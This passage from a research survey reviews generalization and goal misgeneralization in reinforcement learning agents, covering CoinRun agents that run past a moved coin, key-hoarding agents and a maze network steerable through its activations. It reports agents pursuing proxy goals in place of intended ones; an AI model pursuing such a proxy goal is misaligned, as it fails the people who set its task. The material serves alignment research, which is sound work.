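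Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these. Cobbe and colleagues added it either by sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one or by increasing PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probabilities over several actions. The two methods helped about equally. Randomness may help because a memorized sequence of button presses stops working once some presses are random, so the agent has to react to where it actually is.

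The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents with random actions trained for 512 million timesteps and those with the L2 penalty for only 256 million. Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining random actions with the other remedies, and could not identify why. They also expect random actions to help less in games that already contain a lot of randomness, and they cite earlier grid maze experiments in which random starts and randomly repeated actions often failed to prevent memorization.

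Ghosh and colleagues' argument might explain why results vary. An agent should act decisively where it knows what to do and try different things where it doesn't. An entropy bonus encourages randomness everywhere, regardless of what the agent has learned, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can lead to very poor performance in some tasks.

### Choosing which levels to replay

In standard training every level is equally likely to come up, even if the agent mastered it long ago. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, instead choose levels by how wrong the critic was on the last attempt. The method works like this:

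1. After each episode, it averages the size of the advantages along the way, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. This is the level's score.
2. It ranks all the levels played so far by their scores, from highest to lowest.
3. When it replays a level, it picks by rank with 90 percent probability. With the remaining 10 percent it picks by how long ago the agent last played the level, because old scores no longer reflect what the agent can do.

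With the settings used for Procgen, choosing levels by rank strongly favours the top of the list. A level's weight is (1/rank)¹⁰, so the second-ranked level gets about a thousandth of the first's weight. The order keeps changing because playing a level updates its score.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels and ten runs per game. The agents' scores on new levels averaged 128 percent of those from ordinary training, with significant gains in ten games. BigFish accounts for 12 of the 28 extra percentage points, because its score nearly tripled from a low base of 3.7. In CoinRun the score rose only from 8.6 to 8.8, which is well within the variation between runs.

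Level replay works better when combined with image augmentation. Adding it to a technique that selects suitable image alterations for each game raised the average from 130 to 176 percent. The effect was largest in Dodgeball, where agents scored 1.7 points with ordinary training, 1.8 with level replay, 5.1 with augmentation and 10.3 with both.

Jiang and colleagues think their method creates a curriculum. The critic is most often wrong about levels at the edge of the agent's ability, where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The agent always fails levels that are far too hard, and the critic correctly predicts this, so those levels keep low scores. The method does seem to work this way in some small maze games with known grades of difficulty, where it moved on to harder levels during training without any information about the grades. In one of these experiments, an agent trained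 with the method on 6,000 levels did better on new levels than an ordinary agent that could draw on all of the roughly four billion possible levels.

Garcin and colleagues have another explanation. When the critic is very accurate about a level, this may be because the network has learned to recognize it. Playing that level less often then keeps the agent from memorizing it further. In their Procgen experiments, level replay improved scores on new levels much more than on training levels, which suggests that it does more than speed up learning. Both explanations could be true of the same agent.

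Garcin and colleagues also tried choosing levels directly by how hard they were to identify from the network's internal state. This reduced the gap more than any other method they tested, but the agents learned so much less that the smaller gap did not make up for it.

Generating extra training levels is another option, but the new levels have to suit the task. In a maze game, Garcin and colleagues used 512 training levels in which green moss tended to lie near the goal and orange lava far from it, so a good agent would follow the moss. Several existing methods generated additional levels without keeping this pattern. Agents trained with these methods played the generated levels well but did badly on both the original training levels and new ones of the same kind, so their generalization gap, the difference between those last two scores, was still small. Garcin and colleagues did better with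 a generator trained to imitate the original levels.

### What never varies in training

Adding training levels also generally improved results in *Super Mario Bros.*, another platform game. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on larger and larger sets of generated levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones. They then shaped the competent agents into three types of player, one that runs, one that kills enemies and one that collects things, so the ability to handle new levels evidently doesn't determine what an agent will do in them.

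In CoinRun, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues point out that the network can therefore split the value it assigns to the end of a level between them in different ways. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All of these give the same estimate in every level the generator makes.

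Adding another 10,000 levels would not separate the coin from the wall, since the two would appear together in those levels too. An L2 penalty or dropout may affect which solution the network learns, but all the solutions still earn the same reward on the training levels. Covering parts of the image sometimes hides the coin, but running right still leads to it. Random actions push the character off its route but don't move the coin, and level replay only selects from levels that all have the coin at the far right.

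## Does an agent that masters new CoinRun levels pursue the coin?

Agents that master new CoinRun levels mostly don't pursue the coin. Agents trained on 100,000 ordinary levels, and in one replication on almost 100 million, handled the obstacles in new levels well but usually ran past a coin that wasn't at the far right. They still collected many coins, because it is easy to run into one by accident on the way to the right-hand end. Comparisons with an invisible coin and with a scripted agent suggest that seeing the coin did little or nothing to attract them. Researchers describe such agents as having the wrong goal, although what they learned may be closer to a habit of moving right.

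### The moved-coin test

Koch, Langosco and colleagues first reported the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues is a revised version that replaced the term "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization".

The researchers trained an agent using PPO and an IMPALA network without memory, so it chose each action from the current image alone. It trained for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 levels of Procgen's CoinRun at the hard setting, with the coin always at the far right. They then tested it on new levels with the coin at a random reachable spot.

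This test changed both the layout and the coin's position. The new layouts probably caused little trouble, since agents trained on far fewer levels already play new ordinary levels about as well as familiar ones. The agent still avoided the obstacles and found its way through the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the right-hand end.

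The agent has nothing to do there, so it uses up the rest of its 1,000 timesteps. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way, and their paper *CoinRun* shows it jumping up and down against the wall with the coin in view behind it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with a different training method and network. They trained ten agents from different random starting points on 99,999,999 levels. From each run they kept the version with the best average reward and tested it for 1,000 episodes. When the coin was in the middle of the level, the agents typically went past it to the end. Videos on the companion web page, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, show an agent dodging monsters, reaching the end and running out of time with no reward. Some of these videos are hand-picked,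 but the page also links to randomly selected ones.

Koch and colleagues' agent had no memory, so it couldn't know that it had passed a coin once the coin had scrolled out of view. Shah and colleagues' agents had an LSTM and could in principle remember the coin and turn back, but they also learned to keep running.

A third network behaved the same way. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a blog post about the project by jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021), reports a test of the published network from *Understanding RL Vision*. That network had trained on an unlimited supply of levels, but when the coin was moved, it ignored the coin and went right, getting the coin only if it happened to run into it. Jacob Hilton, who led the work on that network, commented on the post that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the test used the Procgen version,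 which doesn't show the character's speed. The coin's position was therefore not the only unfamiliar thing in the test. Still, the network evidently kept enough skill to reach the end of the level.

### Coins collected by accident

Armstrong and colleagues tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved, and it got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. Taken alone, this result could mean that the agent pursues the coin but fails to get it about two times in five.

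For comparison, a scripted agent ignored the screen and picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, so moving right is enough to explain most of the coins the trained agent got.

That leaves a difference of 3.63 percentage points. With 50,000 levels for each agent, chance would typically produce a difference of only about 0.3 points, so this one is real, but it needn't come from attraction to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent was probably just better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. An agent that survives longer passes more coins. Skill could also make the trained agent miss coins, for example if a well-timed jump carries it over one that a clumsier agent would have bumped into. Even if the whole difference came from attraction to the coin, it would amount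 to only about 8 percent of the coins that the scripted agent missed.

The scripted agent isn't an ideal comparison, because it can't see the coin and is also less skilled than the trained agent. A better test is to make the coin invisible to the trained agent but leave it in the level, where it still earns the reward. If the agent collects as many invisible coins as visible ones, it wasn't steering towards the coin.

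Shah and colleagues tested agents trained on ordinary levels with the coin visible and with it invisible, and the rewards were nearly identical. They conclude that these agents got their rewards by hitting the coin at random on the way to the end of the level. Koch and colleagues also used an invisible-coin baseline in the 2022 version of their paper, and their agent did slightly better than it.

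| Experiment | Training levels | Comparison | Result with moved coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues, 2022 version | 100,000 | Invisible coin | Trained agent slightly better |
| Shah and colleagues | 99,999,999 | Invisible coin | Nearly identical rewards |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 100,000 | Scripted agent that moves right | 59.13% against 55.50% |

The coin may have weakly influenced some of these agents, perhaps when it was very close, but it clearly didn't guide them through the level. The three experiments' findings are more consistent on this point than their raw scores. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the 2022 paper's. One of that paper's researchers told them that their scoring method was reasonable and that the two groups had used different baselines.

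The share of coins an agent collects by accident also depends on where the coins are. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. Another method might put more coins on side ledges, where an agent running right would miss them. A score of 59 percent therefore depends partly on how coins were placed in the test levels.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

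Accidental coins also hide some of the behaviour the experiment is meant to reveal. Collecting the coin ends the episode, even if the agent would otherwise have gone on to the wall. Koch and colleagues count a goal failure only when the agent reaches the end of the level without the coin, so their count leaves out these episodes.

Koch and colleagues counted dying and getting stuck as capability failures, but an agent can also get stuck because of its goal. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the coin is at the edge of a platform with monsters behind it, and the trained agent stays on the left and doesn't approach. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent is trying to get past the monsters, which is dangerous, while an agent that wanted the coin could jump straight to it and end the level before the monsters came near. Koch and colleagues would count this as a capability failure,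 even though the proxy goal seems to have caused it. This is only one level, and the explanation is a guess about the agent's behaviour, but it suggests that the count may miss some cases of goal misgeneralization.

A more direct check is to score the agent on the proxy goal as well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for other games, including Keys and Chests, a maze game in which the agent needs keys to open chests but is rewarded only for opening chests. The researchers recorded the average number of keys the agent carried. The distinguishing levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on collecting them. The researchers never used this measure in training. They also checked how well the agents played levels where the two goals did not conflict, since a poor score there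 would suggest that the agents couldn't play the game.

The CoinRun equivalent would be to reward the agent for reaching the right-hand end and compare its scores on ordinary and moved-coin levels. An agent that had learned to run right should do about equally well on both, except where reaching the coin ends the episode early.

### Far more levels than the ordinary gap requires

In the Procgen games, agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the ordinary generalization gap. Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, and Shah and colleagues on about 100 million, but the agents still learned to run right.

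Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that, given enough training levels and time, their algorithms would learn a near-optimal policy for "*all* CoinRun levels". But that includes only levels made by their generator, and a high score on those levels is not evidence that the agent is looking for the coin.

Large training sets play a part in goal misgeneralization because they make agents competent enough for it to be visible. Koch and colleagues' first condition for the failure is that the training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations. If an agent trained on only 100 levels failed on a level where the coin had been moved, it would be hard to tell whether it had pursued the wrong goal or played badly. An agent trained on 100,000 levels plays well enough that one can see where it is going.

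### What the critic responds to

The policy chooses the agent's actions, but the critic can also show what the network has learned. In ordinary levels, the critic of the network from *Understanding RL Vision* seemed to assign value to the coin, and one of the network's features seemed to detect coins. Yet the network's policy ignored coins that were out of place, so jbkjr and Langosco asked whether the critic ignores them too.

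They looked at this in three ways:

- They used the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to highlight the parts of the image that raised the critic's estimate. In moved-coin levels, the coin generally no longer raised it.
- They searched again for the network's main features, this time using moved-coin levels. Instead of one coin feature they found several that responded to coins in combination with something else, such as saws or coloured ground. The network seemed to detect coins in some way that depended on the surroundings, but they couldn't tell exactly how.
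- They followed the critic's estimate through one whole episode. It may have risen slightly when the coin appeared. It rose far more when the agent was about to reach the end wall.

In a comment, Jacob Hilton gave reasons to be careful with the first two results. jbkjr and Langosco had used moved-coin levels both to select the most important features and to measure their effect on the critic, so the old coin feature might still have had some effect, but too little to be selected. If its effect had fallen, the network might no longer have detected coins in unusual places, or it might have detected them but given them less weight. Hilton thought both were probably involved. He also warned against naming a feature after the images that activate it most strongly, because these are extreme cases. One feature in his own work looked like a saw detector in such images but often responded to platforms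 without saws.

The third result is easier to interpret, but it comes from a single episode. Koch and colleagues later added maps that show how strongly each pixel affects the critic's estimate. The end wall had a large effect in both ordinary and moved-coin levels, while the coin, enemies and saws did only occasionally. The maps don't reliably show whether an object raises or lowers the estimate (saws sometimes seemed to raise it), so the researchers looked only at the size of the effect. They conclude that the end wall appears more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

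This fits their agent's small advantage over the invisible-coin baseline. It also fits the training setup, in which the coin and the end wall always appeared together, so the critic could predict reward without learning which of them it came from.

### A wall that the agent can pass through

In ordinary CoinRun, the proxy goals "run to the right" and "go to the end wall" are practically the same, since the wall stops the character from going any further right.

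For the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues separated the two by changing the end wall so that the character could pass through it. The agent went through in all 114 trials, even though its critic's estimate was highest on the near side of the wall.

If the policy had been choosing actions to maximize the critic's estimate, it would have stopped at the wall. But the critic influences the policy only during training, and only through situations the agent meets. The agent had never gone past an end wall in training, so its training never included the drop in the estimate that could have taught it to stop there.

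The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned from the same levels to expect a reward near the end wall. Both worked well in training. Koch and colleagues' original description of the policy's proxy goal, "reach the far right end of the level", is slightly inaccurate, because the agent doesn't treat the end as a place to stop.

The test also makes it harder to say what "the agent" wants, because someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the network valued the end wall, and would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

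### A goal or a habit of moving right?

The passable wall supports the objection that "goal" is too strong a word for a set of reflexes. An agent with a habit of moving right would go through the wall, while an agent whose goal was to be at the end of the level would not.

Koch and colleagues use "goal" in a modest sense, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. On this view, the agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. The goal doesn't have to be written down anywhere in the network. Hilton agreed with the description, at least before the test with the passable wall, writing that there was "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

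The formal definition in the 2022 version, which compares a goal and a fixed rule as explanations of an agent's path, comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system an *agent* when one explains it by a goal and a *device* when one explains it by a rule. Any system can be described in both ways. Starting from even odds, they calculate

probability that the system is an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

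where *G* is the probability of the observed path averaged over all candidate goals, and *D* is its probability averaged over all candidate rules.

The experiment used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each of which could be a goal. The candidate rules could use only the last move and the kind of square directly ahead. The results favoured an agent by about 900 to 1 for a path that went straight to one balloon, and a device by more than 100 million to 1 for a path that ran in circles. A 66-step path to a balloon that was hard to reach still counted as an agent's, although the shortest route took 36 steps.

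The most relevant case for CoinRun is a system that turned whenever it came to a wall. The method classifies it as a device, even though it may seem to want to avoid walls, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts its path much better than any of the four goals. In CoinRun, "go right, and jump when there is an obstacle" looks like the same kind of rule.

Whether it would also count as a device depends on which rules one allows. The rule for CoinRun is short if it can refer to saws, chasms and enemies. If it has to start from the image's 12,288 numbers, it is enormously long, and "it is trying to get to the right" is a much simpler description. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to the current position, but describing it as a mechanism would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary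 numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. For a thermostat, by contrast, the two descriptions are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge, and call the resulting probability subjective.

Koch and colleagues' own check of the method, on scripted paths through a grid, doesn't settle the question for CoinRun. No trained network produced these paths, and the candidate goal-seekers could use their position in the grid, while the candidate rules could use only the kind of square ahead. A rule that used position could also produce a direct route to the old target, although there would be vastly more such rules to average over.

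Shah and colleagues use a simpler definition, in which an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the agent performs that task well there without further training. Unlike the earlier definition, theirs also requires the agent to be *capable* of the intended goal, which they provisionally take to mean that it would do well after a small amount of extra training. Otherwise, they would call the failure one of capability. The CoinRun agent probably meets this condition, because it can already run and jump to most places in a level, and agents that encounter moved coins during training learn to collect them.

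This definition of "goal" doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings, so calling the behaviour a habit isn't really an objection. The drawback is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. On a level where the coin has been moved, the CoinRun agent's behaviour fits both "reach the end wall" and "keep moving right", and telling them apart required a new kind of level.

The two descriptions can lead to different predictions, so the dispute is about more than wording. If the only way to the right-hand end began with a long detour to the left, an agent with the goal of getting there should take the detour, while one with a habit of moving right should get stuck. Ordinary CoinRun levels don't require such detours, and the tests with a moved coin didn't add any.

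In a different game, describing agents as having preferences has helped researchers predict choices they had not yet looked at. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, each agent played mazes with two objects, and the researchers recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Half of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

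Nothing in the training required an agent to choose consistently between such objects. It could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To test for this, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73 percent of those pairs, while guessing would get about half right. So a list of 24 numbers summarized most of an agent's choices.

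This meets Dennett's test, and it makes it harder to claim that talk of goals never adds anything to a description of such small networks. But a network that simply reacted more strongly to some shapes than to others would also choose consistently, so the result doesn't show how the network chooses. It also doesn't apply directly to CoinRun, where the agent isn't choosing between objects. The simplest description that fits all the CoinRun tests is that the agent skilfully moves right. At the passable wall, "go right" predicted what it would do better than "get to the end" did.

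## Why did the agents learn one goal rather than another?

In ordinary CoinRun levels, running right and reaching the coin earn the same reward, so the reward could not determine which of the two an agent learned. The outcome depended on the network and the training method, which make some solutions easier to learn than others. Langosco and colleagues guess that agents tend to learn goals that are simple or that give frequent feedback. Experiments in a small grid support the guess about simplicity, but there is little evidence about frequent feedback. In one maze game, changing only the random seed of the training run produced an equally skilled agent with a different goal.

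### Two conditions and two guesses

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over, and there must be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. The second condition follows from the agent's success in training, because whatever goal it seems to pursue must have earned a high reward there.

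The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the failure. An agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels could have learned to seek the coin even though both conditions held. The conditions are also easy to meet, because most real problems require varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the result depends mostly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

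The researchers expect that when an agent learns a proxy instead of the intended goal, the proxy is easier to learn. They suggest two possible reasons. The proxy may depend on features that are simpler or suit the network better, or it may be "denser", meaning that it gives the agent feedback more often. They compare this to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

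Running right fits both guesses, so CoinRun alone can't show which is correct. For most of a long level, the coin is out of view and the agent has to go right. Once the coin appears, continuing to the right collects it, so learning to steer towards coins would add little or nothing to the reward. Running right also makes progress at almost every timestep, while the agent gets the coin only once, at the end.

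### Are simpler goals easier to find?

A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, gives a reason to expect agents to learn simple goals. Its example is a network with only three weights, so every possible network is a point in three-dimensional space. The networks that pursue a goal form a surface if the goal requires one weight to have a particular value, and a line if it requires two weights to have particular values. Training that starts at a random point is more likely to reach the surface than the line. The post reports no experiments, and one reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more.

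*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) measured both the order and the simplicity. The agent is a mouse in an empty 11-by-11 grid, and it earns more the sooner it reaches the cheese. In one set of runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and at a random spot in the rest. Going straight to the cheese was always best, but the agents learned to do so in stages separated by long periods of little change.

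To measure simplicity, Elliott and colleagues estimated the *local learning coefficient*. Roughly, it is lower when more small changes to the weights leave performance almost unchanged. The table gives the averages for 25 agents.

| Stage | What the agent does | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
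| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The agents learned a simple corner-seeking policy first and the more complex intended one later. Elliott and colleagues point out that if training had stopped at the second stage, the agents would have appeared to show goal misgeneralization.

They also prove a result about an idealized learner that weighs all possible policies against each other. To a good approximation, it favours the policy with the lowest value of

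*n* × regret + complexity × ln *n*

where *n* is the number of episodes it has learned from, and *regret* is the reward the best possible policy would earn minus what this policy earns. Suppose the corner policy has a complexity of 126 and loses 0.05 points per episode, while the cheese policy has a complexity of 329 and loses nothing. The learner then favours the corner policy until it has seen about 43,000 episodes, and the cheese policy after that. If the corner policy lost nothing either, the learner would favour it however many episodes it saw. Ordinary CoinRun resembles this last case, since running right costs almost no reward there.

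Real training adjusts one network step by step rather than weighing all policies at once, and Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relation between the two processes is still unknown. Their measure also can't yet be used to predict which goal an agent will learn, because measuring a policy's complexity requires a trained network with that policy.

### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in Procgen's Maze game to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In training, the agent had always reached something yellow and reached a line at the same moment, so more frequent feedback can't explain the choice. Simplicity might explain it, because colour is directly present in the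 image, while the network has to compute a shape from several pixels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out whether this was the reason. They first noticed a problem with the original test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the red line disappear in about half of them and the gem in about a fifth. Because the agent often couldn't see the line, the 89 percent is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems.

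The researchers therefore built a simpler version, with small mazes that have no dead ends and objects that stay visible. Trained agents needed 4 steps on average to reach an object, while random movement took 96. On their way to a visible object, agents stepped on an invisible one about 20 percent of the time, so choosing an object in 80 percent of mazes counts as a full preference. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference.

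But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line to the gem. An agent looking for something yellow should have gone for the gem.

The researchers attribute the agents' choices to how the network receives the image, which arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so in training the network can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green grid. A red line on a black background doesn't show up in the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid will go to the yellow gem, the only object it detects. If the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, both show up in the green grid, and the agent may choose the line because it has the familiar shape.

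To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents in mazes with black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. About as many agents preferred one as the other. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that those agents used both the red and green grids. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from which grid each network happened to use.

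One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line shows up only in the red grid. They expected no goal misgeneralization this time, but when they offered a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the gem. They say they cannot explain this.

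Brown and Young found the opposite preference in their maze agents. After training on one coloured shape, the agents tended to pursue objects with the same shape more than objects with the same colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. Brown and Young's agents also used convolutional networks and PPO, but the images, colours and shapes were different. So even if agents learn the simpler feature, it is hard to predict which feature that will be, because what is simple for a network depends on details that a person looking at the screen could easily miss.

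### Same training, different goals

Each training run has its own random seed, separate from the seeds of the levels. In the experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, this seed determined the network's starting weights and which training levels the agent got. The 100 agents trained on the yellow line differed only in this seed, yet some strongly preferred the green line to the yellow gem and others preferred the gem. Most of them were still good at getting through the maze, and their training had not shown which object they would choose.

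Some preferences were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, a researcher who trained ten agents would have about a 2 percent chance of getting one like it.

With so many agents and tests, a few odd results will occur by chance, and the researchers dismiss one of theirs for this reason. But that agent's preferences were close to even. Random variation in the test levels can't explain a strong preference, because each agent played 1,000 levels per pair.

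The CoinRun result appears much more stable. Langosco and colleagues say their agents behaved consistently across several training seeds, and Shah and colleagues' ten agents also typically ran past the coin. The results may differ because the red and green grids are about equally easy to use, so small accidents early in training can determine which one an agent uses, while running right is much easier to learn than seeking the coin.

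### How a means can become a goal

In the examples so far, the proxy goal and the intended goal led to the same place in training. Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from Procgen's Heist game, is different because the agent is rewarded for opening chests, and keys are only useful for opening them. Each chest uses up one key.

The agent was trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show how many keys it has.

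Suppose a training level has three keys and six chests. Every key can open a chest, so every key is worth one reward. A critic that has learned this will raise its estimate of future reward when the agent picks up a key. PPO then makes picking up keys more likely, even though the key itself earns nothing. In a test level with six keys and three chests, the fourth key is worthless. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would stop at three. But the training levels never gave the agent more keys than it could use, so a rule for when to stop would not have changed its reward.

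Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because this gives more frequent feedback than opening chests. This is only partly convincing, because an agent that plays well in the training levels collects keys and opens chests about equally often. Collecting keys may still give more feedback early in training, since the agent needs a key before it can open a chest and probably picks up some keys that it never gets to use. But "take every key" is also a simpler rule than "take as many keys as there are chests", and the agent may have learned it for that reason. This experiment can't show which explanation is right. A test would have to change how often the agent gets feedback while keeping the rules equally simple, and Langosco and colleagues did not try this.

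Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern in another small game, which *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* also discusses. The agent earns points for apples and can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. It trained in short episodes, when monsters were nearly always present. In a longer test, it kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Both agents had learned to collect something that was useful throughout training, and neither had any reason to learn when it stops being useful.

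### A network with two goals

An agent may learn more than one of the possible goals. In another of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in or near the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

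Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. The researchers could predict the outcome correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was shorter.

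Straight-line distance to the cheese would not matter to an agent that was simply looking for the quickest route, because that depends on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues therefore think that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger the agent to pursue it. The evidence is fairly weak, since leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 percent. Still, the agent's choice clearly depends on the maze, and the researchers describe the agent as having several goals that depend on the context.

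They then looked for these goals inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. They picked out by eye 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. To check whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the activations in them with ones from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, though apparently not only, through the cheese's location.

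The researchers could also steer the agent without training it further. When they set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but putting real cheese in the target spot worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

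In another experiment, they recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted this change while the agent was playing. The agent mostly behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding a similar change for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, and the two edits could be combined. But adding the cheese change did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner change did not make it avoid the corner.

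So this network had learned to detect the cheese and could go to it, but something else often determined where it went. By contrast, the coin hardly attracted the CoinRun agents. A likely reason is that the cheese was not always on the same square in training, so the agent needed to see it to find the last few steps. Two similar networks, trained with the cheese always in the corner square or within a 2-by-2 area, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area.

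Researchers have since used interpretability methods on other small agents. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network plans its moves in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that must use feedback to work out which shapes belong in which buckets. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the agent's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features matched particular actions under particular rules. Such work could help show what a trained agent has learned, but it doesn't predict what training will produce.

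### Predicting the goal before training

Brown and Young tried to predict their agents' preferences from a description of the training alone. Their model gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its colour and shape until their sum reaches a certain level. The more *salient* a feature is, meaning the more readily the network learns to value it, the larger its share of the increase.

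For example, suppose the level is 5 and shapes get four times the share that colours get. After training on a red cross, "cross" is worth 4 and "red" is worth 1. If the agent then trains on a red ring, the ring starts at 1 because it is red, so it needs only 4 more points. "Ring" gets 3.2 and "red" gets 0.8. The agent now values a blue cross at 4 and a blue ring at 3.2, so it still prefers crosses, even though it trained most recently on a ring.

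These numbers are invented, but Brown and Young saw both effects in real agents. Values from the first stage of training persisted through the second, and a feature that was already valuable held back the learning of new ones. Their full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. Some of these agents had a second, unrewarded object in their training mazes. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained on one object, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two objects in succession. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to have a fairly small effect overall.

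This is real prediction, but within narrow limits. Brown and Young first had to measure the choices of many similar agents to learn how salient each feature was. They trained only one agent for each training history, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary with the random seed. They also chose the list of features themselves. If Ramanauskas and Şimşek had made such a list for the yellow line, they might well have included "yellow" and "line" but not "bright in the green grid". For CoinRun, someone would have had to think of "further to the right" as a possible goal before the agent learned it.

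## How many levels with a moved coin does it take to change the goal?

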